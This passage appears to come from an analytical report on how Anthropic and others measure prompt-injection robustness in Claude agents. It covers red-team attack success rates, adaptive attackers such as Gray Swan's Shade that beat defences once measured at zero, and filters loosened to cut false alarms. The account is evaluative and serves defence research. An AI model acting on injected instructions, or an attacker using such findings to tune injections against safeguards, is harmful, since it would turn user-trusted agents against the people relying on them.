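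The origin of the attacks is a bigger concern. Professional red-teamers developed them against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them on the other models. Anthropic acknowledges that the attacks may miss weaknesses specific to newer models. It also doesn't report that the red-teamers practiced against auto mode, as an attacker trying to beat it would. Reported attack success rates had also been near zero for most of the twelve defenses that adaptive attacks beat in 2025.

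Newer attackers succeeded in two kinds of test where Anthropic had earlier measured attack success rates of zero. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 with reasoning resisted every attack in the computer-screen test, even with 200 tries per scenario and no safeguards. Anthropic and Gray Swan then built a stronger attacker, and by February attacks on the same model succeeded on 28.0% of tries and in 78.6% of scenarios. In the coding test, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 was 0% with or without safeguards. When Shade could no longer beat the latest models, Gray Swan trained a new version of it on Opus 4.6 and other past models. That version succeeded on 7.03% of its tries against Opus 4.8.

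So the July result is strong evidence that auto mode stops good attacks written for other targets, but weak evidence about how it handles an attacker who has studied it. Outsiders haven't provided the missing evidence. Before releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic and Gray Swan held a one-week contest with prizes for successful injections, but they tested the Claude models without the outer safeguards. In July, Anthropic was still setting up the equivalent contest for Opus 5.

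Measuring the model apart from its safeguards is also getting harder. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, that outside evaluators must now leave on the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests. When a classifier triggers, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs on Gray Swan's public benchmark. The rate of successful injections was about the same with the substitute (0.06%) as without it (0.07%), but a score measured with the classifiers on now partly reflects Opus 4.8's behavior.

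### False alarms

Anthropic updated its browser safeguards with Opus 4.6 and reported that the new version raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use. But attackers also broke two more of the February test's 389 scenarios for each of the three models. The count rose from one to three for Opus 4.6, from four to six for Opus 4.5, and from six to eight for Sonnet 4.5. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic again accepted a slightly higher rate of successful attacks in coding than Opus 4.7 had with safeguards, in return for what it called a better balance with false positives.

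In both cases a developer loosened a filter to reduce false alarms, as one would expect from the history of network monitoring. The trade may well have been a good one, but outsiders can't judge because Anthropic gives no false positive rate for either version. If the rate fell from 15% to 1%, the filter would still disrupt about one of the manager's hundred emails every day, whereas a fall from 0.15% to 0.01% would take her from about one disrupted email a week to one every hundred days.

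The injection results also don't include how many ordinary tasks the agents completed with safeguards on and off. In the 2025 tests of detectors, that count showed how much ordinary work PIGuard prevented. Anthropic thinks well enough of auto mode to make it the default in Claude Code, so it presumably doesn't block nearly as much ordinary work, but outside readers can't check this.

The figures with safeguards on describe Anthropic's own products. An operator who builds an email assistant on one of these models needs to find out whether the probes and the action classifier come with the model. If they don't, the relevant figures are those with safeguards off.

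### What other developers publish

These gaps are visible partly because Anthropic publishes so much. VentureBeat noted in February that the Opus 4.6 card breaks down attack success by type of task, number of tries and safeguard setting. In a later article on Opus 4.8, it wrote that other developers' cards don't break down results by type of task.

Google and OpenAI have published detailed work on both model training and outer defenses, but neither has published a matching comparison of results with and without the outer defenses. The swarm study includes one small test with Google's outer defenses on, but the results aren't comparable with those of its main experiments. OpenAI has published success rates for GPT-5.6's training but not for Safe Url.

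The difference in disclosure also affects rankings. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Claude models run without their injection safeguards, while competitors' models run through their public services, which Anthropic says may or may not include extra protection. A competitor's score could therefore measure the model alone or the model with added protection, and a company comparing models cannot tell which.
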